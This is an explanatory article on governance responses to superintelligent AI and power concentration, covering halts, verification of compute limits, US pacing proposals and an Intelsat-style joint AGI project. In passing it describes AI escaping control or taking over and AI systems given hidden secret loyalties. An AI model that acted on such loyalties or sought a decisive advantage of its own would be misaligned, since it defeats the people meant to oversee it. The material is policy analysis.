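# Policy and governance responses to power struggles over superintelligent AI

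## How superintelligent AI could change who holds power

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion. By December 2026 no developer had announced such a system, but the leading companies are trying to build one, and whoever controls it could gain wealth, military force and political influence on a scale that no existing institution has had to check. The policy debate is partly about machines escaping human control and partly about the older problem of who gets to decide for everyone else. Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

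Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, and many proposals concern this stage, before superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, making progress much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. A company or country that went through this first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, and compute means the chips and data centres they use to train and run those systems.

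As of December 2026, AI is already speeding up AI research, but by how much is uncertain. Between August and October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this speed-up at Anthropic, a frontier developer. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR (2026) discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.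 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must work roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, because progress also depends on compute. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's study of a single company.

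### Why rulers and owners depend on other people

Even a dictator needs many people who could refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats this dependence as a check on power that does not have to be written into a constitution, and that advanced AI could remove.

The clearest way AI could shift power is by replacing soldiers. A president who wants to overturn an election by force needs officers to pass down the order and soldiers to carry it out. Any of them can refuse, and soldiers often do refuse to help with coups. If robots and autonomous weapons replaced these people, the outcome would depend heavily on whose orders the machines follow. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could go wrong without anyone planning a coup. A military in a tense standoff buys robot soldiers in a hurry, and the supplier trains them to follow both the law and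 the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

Officials can refuse orders too. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line carried out the dismissal, but the whole country learned what was happening because of the refusals. Officials also leak documents, ask for orders in writing and testify afterwards. If a government ran on AI systems built to put presidential instructions first, with only minimal legal checks, far fewer people would be in a position to do any of this.

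Company owners depend on workers in much the same way. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who needs that many people has to pay them and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. Workers can strike, and skilled ones can leave for a competitor. Davidson and colleagues estimate that spending on human labour is around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, which gives an idea of how much bargaining power workers could lose. If AI and robots could do the same jobs for less, a strike would cost the employer very little.

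Governments also depend on taxpayers. Healthy, educated citizens do more productive work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a cynical government has a reason to look after them. A state that drew most of its revenue from a handful of AI companies would lose that reason and have a strong one to keep those companies happy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies and states have served human interests because they could not work without human participation.

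The amount of automation needed to end this dependence differs from group to group. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside, so a partly automated military could be enough for one. A general strike keeps its force until machines can do nearly all of the strikers' work. Developers could train the AI systems that replace people to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would, and Davidson and colleagues expect real pressure for this in armies and governments. But someone has to choose to do so, and heads of state and company executives have reasons to prefer obedient systems.

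### Concentration and permutation

Losing these checks would change how much power the people at the top hold, and it could also change who those people are. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) distinguish two effects. Concentration of power means that wealth or influence becomes more unequally held, in the extreme case by one person or group. Permutation of power means that future wealth and influence no longer follow present wealth and influence, whether or not they become more unequal.

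The table illustrates the difference with an invented world in which five actors hold all the wealth. It gives each actor's percentage share before and after three possible transitions.

| Actor | Before | Concentration only | Permutation only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 80 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 40 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 8 | 80 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 25 | 10 |
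| Correlation with "before" | | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.38 |

Under concentration alone, A doubles its share and every actor keeps its rank. Under permutation alone, the same five shares go to different actors, so inequality stays the same, but an actor's old share no longer predicts its new one. In the last column, D moves from fourth place to holding nearly everything.

A has good reason to fear a permutation but may not mind concentration at all. If the five actors' shares were reassigned at random, each would get 20 on average, which is a large expected gain for E and half of A's current share. But Bostrom and colleagues note that people who favour redistribution usually want narrower gaps, and the gaps stay the same if a few of the poor trade places with the rich. A reshuffle can also work like a lottery in which actors hold tickets in proportion to their present wealth. Each actor's expected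 share then stays the same, but cautious actors would still prefer to avoid the reshuffle.

### Four mechanisms

Bostrom and colleagues claim that both outcomes are more likely to reach extremes during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, though they do not predict either one. They illustrate this with four mechanisms.

One way superintelligent AI could change who holds power is by shifting income from labour to capital. Wages are distributed more evenly than shares, land and other assets. If AI substitutes for most labour, owners of capital will receive a larger share of national income and inequality will grow, other things equal. The new distribution could also persist across generations, because parents can pass on assets much more easily than talent.

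Superintelligent AI could also shift power through first-mover advantage. In some scenarios, the first superintelligent system gives whoever controls it (or the system itself, if nobody does) a decisive strategic advantage, and the future then depends on how that one actor uses it. How far ahead a single developer could get is disputed.

Economic churn mostly changes the ranking of who holds wealth and power. When technology changes fast and unpredictably, some people turn out to be well placed or make lucky bets, while others' skills and businesses lose value. The standard defence is to own a little of everything, but private companies are often closed to ordinary investors, and a country committed to one industry cannot switch quickly. By the time a new kind of asset is obviously rising, much of the gain may be gone. Even a perfectly diversified fortune can drop in the ranking when someone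 else bets everything on one risky technology and wins.

Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 is a small example of both churn and the return to capital. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) cites a calculation by the financier Steven Rattner that, at that day's close, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The stakes averaged about $82 million per person at a company founded in 2021. The comparison is less startling than it sounds, because net worth subtracts debts, which leave many poorer households with little, and because the stakes were valued at a single day's share price.

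Finally, automated policing and surveillance could let a regime stay in power with less support from wider elites or the public. The regime's members could keep more of the national output for themselves and control citizens' behaviour in much finer detail than a human police force can.

### The contenders

Frontier developers have the most to gain from winning and are very vulnerable if they don't. Cotra observed in June 2026, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of each other in capabilities, so each has to worry that a rival will pull ahead. They also depend on suppliers for chips and computing power. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control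 more than two-thirds of AI compute.

The home governments of AI companies, chiefly those of the United States and China, could gain military strength and faster economic growth, but they could also lose authority to a company more capable than the state that regulates it. Power may also shift within a government, for example from a legislature or court to a president. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) guesses that there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The numbers are largely gut estimates, but they reflect the useful point that a company would first have to overcome its own government.

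Rival states fear that another state will gain a decisive strategic advantage over them, which gives them reasons to race, bargain, or steal. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a system able to automate AI research, and perhaps the trained model itself.

States without frontier AI have less to bargain with. They could gain a great deal from cheap medicine and science, and could lose industries that compete on low wages, while others make the decisions. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments of the Global South watching without taking part as American AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29. The commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

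Investors gain if a larger share of income goes to capital and they own the right assets. They lose if a government takes over their companies or a competitor makes those companies worthless. Workers could lose wages and the ability to strike, except for the few whose employers pay them in valuable shares. Members of the public could become richer while losing political power. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, considers a future in which most people have no political say but live better than today's richest people, for as long as the powerful allow them to. It also argues that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most of the powerful, who would otherwise lose to whichever rival won.

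### Three ways power could shift

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group, by force or by dismantling legal limits. A head of state might use military AI that obeys one person, or an attacker might hack an army's machines. Davidson and colleagues worry in particular about secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. If AI systems had replaced a company's engineers, its chief executive could have them build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and armies and ministries could end up using systems that have it.

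A company or country could come to dominate the world economy without staging a coup. Suppose one with a tenth of world output doubles its output every year while everyone else's grows at 3.5%. It would pass half of world output in a little over three years and 99% in just over ten. Existing governments might remain in place but have little ability to enforce decisions the leader opposed. This calculation assumes that nobody copies, taxes or attacks the leader, and 80,000 Hours lists further complications, but it shows how quickly faster growth can outweigh a smaller starting size.

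The public could also lose influence gradually, even if every institution stays in place. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate offering the best material handouts wins, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what voters believe. Citizens who rely on AI advisers built by the dominant companies might never notice their loss of influence. Experts disagree about which of these routes matters most, but each makes the others easier because money buys political influence and control of a government brings in money.

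Proposals for dealing with all this fall into six broad groups.

- Governments could stop or slow the development of superintelligence until they have settled who will control it and how.
- Several governments could build it together in one joint project, so that none of them gets it alone.
- One country or alliance could stay ahead and use its lead to deter rivals from seizing or abusing the technology.
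- Private companies could go on building it while people all over the world own shares in them and receive part of the profits.
- Many developers could compete and give wide access to their strongest systems, so that nobody has AI far more capable than everyone else's.
- Lawmakers and developers could bind whoever controls the systems with rules, audits and technical limits that no single leader can remove.

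## Stopping or slowing development until control is settled

If nobody has superintelligence, nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. This argument for not building it yet holds even if engineers can make it obey, because someone would still have to decide whom it obeys. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that, on the present path, a private company will build it with very little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. As long as nobody builds it, governments and companies still need soldiers, workers and taxpayers, so the public keeps its bargaining power. Stopping for too long is also easier to correct than building too soon, because development can resume later, but the public may have no way to regain that power once it is lost.

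Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and their greatest fear is that AI nobody controls will wipe out humanity. They add that people who don't share this fear could still support a halt for other reasons.

### Bans, conditional halts and slower development

A ban forbids superintelligence and has no end date. A conditional halt stops development until certain conditions are met. A slowdown lets companies continue development, but with waiting periods or other limits on its speed.

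The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give ordinary people a say in whether to build it, but the statement doesn't specify how to measure their support or who would own the superintelligence.

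Scher and colleagues describe how governments could implement such a prohibition. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and there are strong controls on misuse. World leaders could also insist on dealing with concentration of power first. The halt might last decades. Others favor a shorter one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are much better. In any conditional halt, whoever judges whether the world has met the conditions decides when the race restarts.

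### How a halt would work

Developers improve AI by using more compute and finding better algorithms, so the MIRI draft restricts both. It measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
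- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Many existing models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of these, and a treaty can't recall the copies, so the draft separately limits further training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe all their numbers as best guesses.

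The draft also limits where AI chips can be. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their data centres and go on running existing models.

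The limit of 16 chips is based on how long a training run would take. At a realistic but optimistic level of efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small undeclared cluster could therefore do a medium-sized run, but a forbidden one would take impractically long. A thousand hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days and could finish a run a hundred times bigger in a little over three years.

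### What inspectors could and could not find

Verification means the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Scher and colleagues combine several because each has gaps.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images, power use and public reports | Data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably those with about 10,000 | Small clusters, and what any chip is computing |
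| Sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians | Clusters that private owners have failed to declare | Chips that a government is helping to hide |
| Monitoring of chip factories | New chips on their way to undeclared sites | Chips sold before the monitoring began |
| Inspectors, cameras, and power and network measurements at declared sites | Large training runs on declared chips | Everything at undeclared sites |
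| Rerunning the work an operator has declared | False statements about what the chips computed | Work on chips the operator never declared |
| Mechanisms inside the chips | Forbidden uses, from a distance | Most things for now, since secure versions may need two to five more years of development |
| Intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small teams that keep quiet |

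Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that wanted to cheat could also undermine its own search. The draft therefore lets the United States and China spy on each other to check compliance and demand inspections at short notice, so neither has to trust the other's register.

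Inspectors who know where the chips are must also be able to tell training from ordinary use. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could slow the connections and leave permitted services working. If they still couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

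### Restrictions on research, and violations

The draft's most controversial part is its restriction on research into more capable general AI. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. The draft restricts the work of a few researchers partly to avoid this monitoring of the wider public.

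Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so interviews and whistleblower programmes are more practical than they would be in a larger field. But a breakthrough can come without warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A new kind of AI that needed few chips could escape the draft's controls altogether.

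States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then possibly sabotage or other disruption of their projects. None of this physically prevents a government from openly leaving the agreement and starting to train, which it could do quickly because the draft leaves existing chips in place. Destroying the chips and dismantling their supply chain might delay such a government by a decade or more, but everyone would lose the useful work the chips do. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet North Korea left it and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure with superintelligence unacceptable. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

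### Proposals in the United States

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban that one country could start alone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition also covers much of what people call AGI. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen.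 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

Many more employees have supported the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, has 1,386 signatories from frontier developers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that companies and countries may need more time, but competition makes it very hard for any of them to slow down alone.

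Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a dangerous release or training run. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it.

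Anthropic has taken some smaller steps. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

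The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the six-week delay will make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the figure is slightly higher. The delay applies to one training run, and Anthropic's other research continues. If the estimate is right, Anthropic also gave up very little of its research lead.

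Waiting periods look more effective in the same model. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60–90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which is 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these numbers depend on one uncertain model of how AI research speeds up.

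Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing could add "an extra year or two". The initial version would provide only a few months, which is very little time for legislatures and voters to settle who should control superintelligence. A regulator could get closer to Amodei's figure by extending the wait. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

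### Who would gain from a halt

A halt would preserve today's distribution of power, including its injustices. Poor countries would still be poor, and some people would die of diseases that a more advanced system might have cured. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up benefits, but they would allow exemptions for medical technology and other safe uses, and existing AI would remain available. People who want a fairer distribution could still vote, strike and tax the rich, and superintelligence might make all three useless. The poor therefore have good reason to fear a badly governed transition, but this does not help a patient who needs the cure now. A halt also would not stop employers and police forces from using existing AI to automate further.

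A halt would also favour whoever led when it began. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their agreement, but their thresholds would partly preserve that lead. A company that had already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep running it, while a latecomer could not legally train an equivalent model. Sharing access to the strongest existing models would reduce this advantage. Their draft agreement offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses but doesn't require the leaders to hand over their models.

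The draft also gives the two leading countries a lot of formal power. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, and each could veto changes. Either could block a new exemption or keep the limits in place after most of the world wanted to lift them. Other countries could join later, but they would have to bargain for a seat. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who has the power to make an agreement work. They are probably right, but a policy meant to prevent domination would then begin by giving two governments authority over everyone else's AI.

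Inspectors would gain new powers over companies and researchers, such as examining training code and data, and the council might be able to disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. They suggest shared international control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that racing to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of permanent authoritarian rule, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research. This argument is convincing when the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so when it is weaker regulation, which would give inspectors less power and also leave more room for a dangerous project.

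Cheating would also become more tempting, because a secret project would have fewer competitors. Scher and colleagues answer that verification doesn't need to find every chip if it keeps secret projects small and slow, and that a cheater would have fewer new algorithms to copy. A country that halted alone would have much less protection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the two countries agreed to pause but there was no global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. How much this helps depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American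 work.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, criticised Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting. The worry is reasonable, because a rich company can easily afford audits that would be a serious burden for a new competitor, and officials who can block training runs may come to favour the companies they know. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks proposed a simpler solution in September. He said that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them without an approval system.

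In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of a slowdown designed by the leading company, because he objects to the industry regulating itself. But he does not conclude that there should be fewer rules, since he thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

Amodei's answer is in the terms of the plan, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Federal law would mostly set a minimum, states could go further, and complying with federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for weak federal rules that override state laws and limit its liability. The waiting period would also hurt the company with the best model most, since its competitors could catch up. But the testing and audit requirements could more easily be used against newcomers,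 and their effect would depend heavily on which companies counted as frontier developers.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that competition makes it very difficult to slow down voluntarily. Amodei wants to keep product liability but doesn't think it is enough. Lawsuits work best when someone can pay for the damage afterwards, and no company could compensate the public for a global catastrophe or a permanent loss of political power.

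## One project run jointly by several governments

A halt only postpones the question of who controls superintelligence. Several governments could instead build it together and share control, so that no president or chief executive could direct it alone. Because the project would include several contenders, it would have fewer rivals to race against, and its members could slow down at dangerous moments without losing their lead. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has drafted a plan for such a project. He starts from the worry that the first AGI project might end up governing the world.

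### The world government argument

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue from five premises that whoever builds AGI first could become a de facto world government without intending to. They describe the note as work in progress from a line of research they don't plan to continue, and they hold its policy conclusions weakly.

1. Developers can align AGI, so it does what its instructions intend. This does not depend on how fast AI improves.
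2. The project's governing board has the last word on those instructions, including when they are unclear or need changing. The board then controls the AGI and any later systems the project builds. This does not depend on speed either.
3. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. This premise is the fast intelligence explosion itself.
4. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage. For this, progress has to be fast, last long enough and not rely much on outsiders.
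5. Nobody takes over the project or matches it in time. Speed matters here too, because other governments need time to notice and react.

If all five conditions hold, the project could build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage other attempts to build superintelligence. Whether to give power back would be up to the project. If progress is slow, competitors will catch up and the first AGI project will be one of several powerful organisations. MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but say nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be.

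The fifth premise is weakest for a private company, because its government has far more force and can take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be hardest for them to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside. A joint project is therefore the most able to become a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar still count this in its favour, because member governments could stop one another from turning it into a dictatorship. They do not claim that a joint project is best overall, and they acknowledge that putting governments in charge could concentrate power further.

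### Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes a design that takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and includes them so that others can criticise them.

| Part of the design | Proposed rule |
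| --- | --- |
| Founding members | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Later members | Other countries, including China; companies can buy equity but cannot vote |
| Equity | 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together, 10% for countries in good standing, 23% for sale to later members |
| Ordinary decisions | More than half of the votes, which follow equity |
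| Major decisions | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Outside training | Members need approval and oversight to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Data centres | Half in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches for the leaders of every founder |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Encrypted and divided among the founders, two-thirds of whom must agree to unlock them |
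| Time limit | New arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first |

The first five founders already share intelligence with each other, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to chipmaking, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. This would give the members a large enough lead to stop and start when they needed to.

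Major decisions include which company to hire, what the AI's constitution may contain, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The members would also vote on whether a non-member was in good standing. To qualify, a country would have to stay below the training limit unless it had permission, and not attack members. It would then receive some of the profits, could pay to use certain models and trade in AI products, and would have a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

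Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving countries other than the United States real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day. In return for sharing influence over those few decisions, it would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States refused. Governments could get a share of the profits more simply by investing in private developers, but ordinary shares would not give them a key to the model weights.

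### Who could pass or block a decision

Suppose the members vote on loosening the constitution's limits on what the AI may do, which is a major decision. MacAskill does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%, so assume an equal split of 1.875% each. Assume also that every share carries a vote. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan vote in favour, while Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea vote against.

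Six of the nine founders agree, which is enough founders, but they have only 52 + (5 × 1.875) = 61.4% of the votes, and the proposal needs 66.7%. It fails unless later members supply another 5.3%. All nine founders together have 67%, barely enough to pass it without later members.

The United States could block any major decision, because the other members together have only 48% of the vote. Any four founders could also block one, because only five would be left in favour. China could not block one alone, even if it bought the whole 23% on sale. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, because it could outvote all the other members combined.

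If only voting shares count towards the total, however, the United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. If companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought the entire 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the American share would be 77.6%. The allies would then depend on the rule that six founders must agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. As drafted, the treaty could let the United States rewrite the AI's constitution by itself. Restoring the rule would fix this, provided the United States accepted it.

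### What happened to Intelsat

The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Americans had the technology to build the satellite network alone, but wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for influence in poorer countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested capital, earned returns on it and received votes according to how much they used the system. The first estimates of use relied on telephone traffic, including long-distance calls within the United States, and gave the Americans 60.1% of the votes.

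The American share of the votes could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. Important decisions needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

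The founders agreed to these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. By 1979 Intelsat had also taken over management of the system from COMSAT, an American company. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The United States agreed to a smaller share later because it expected its technological lead to shrink and cared most about the early decisions. An intelligence explosion could instead make its lead grow. The United States might then have little reason to give anything up when the treaty was renegotiated, and under MacAskill's rules it could veto any change. This is a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

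Satellites also never gave one member the means to overpower the others. Armed forces built separate systems for secret communications, whereas the same AGI could run a business and plan a war. But American allies have more to bargain with now than in the 1960s, when European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite network but lacked the technology. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can currently replace. This would give the Netherlands the most leverage before the project had all the chips it needed.

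CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another common model for a joint AGI project. Each member state has one vote in its council, so no country comes close to the share the United States had in Intelsat. But CERN exists to do science and publishes its results. Forethought considers Intelsat a useful addition to this model because people would probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The founders would therefore have to divide profits and decide who could use the technology, which is much harder than sharing research papers.

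### How the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control. An American committee proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's supply of bomb materials and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have an overwhelming advantage if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill's scattered data centres serve a similar purpose.

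The financier Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version in June. Violators would face punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and could not use a Security Council veto to prevent it. The Soviet Union would first have to allow a survey of its resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway, after learning Soviet secrets and giving up very little.

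Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. By the end of the year, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, all American allies, had privately complained about American inflexibility, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that on December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949.

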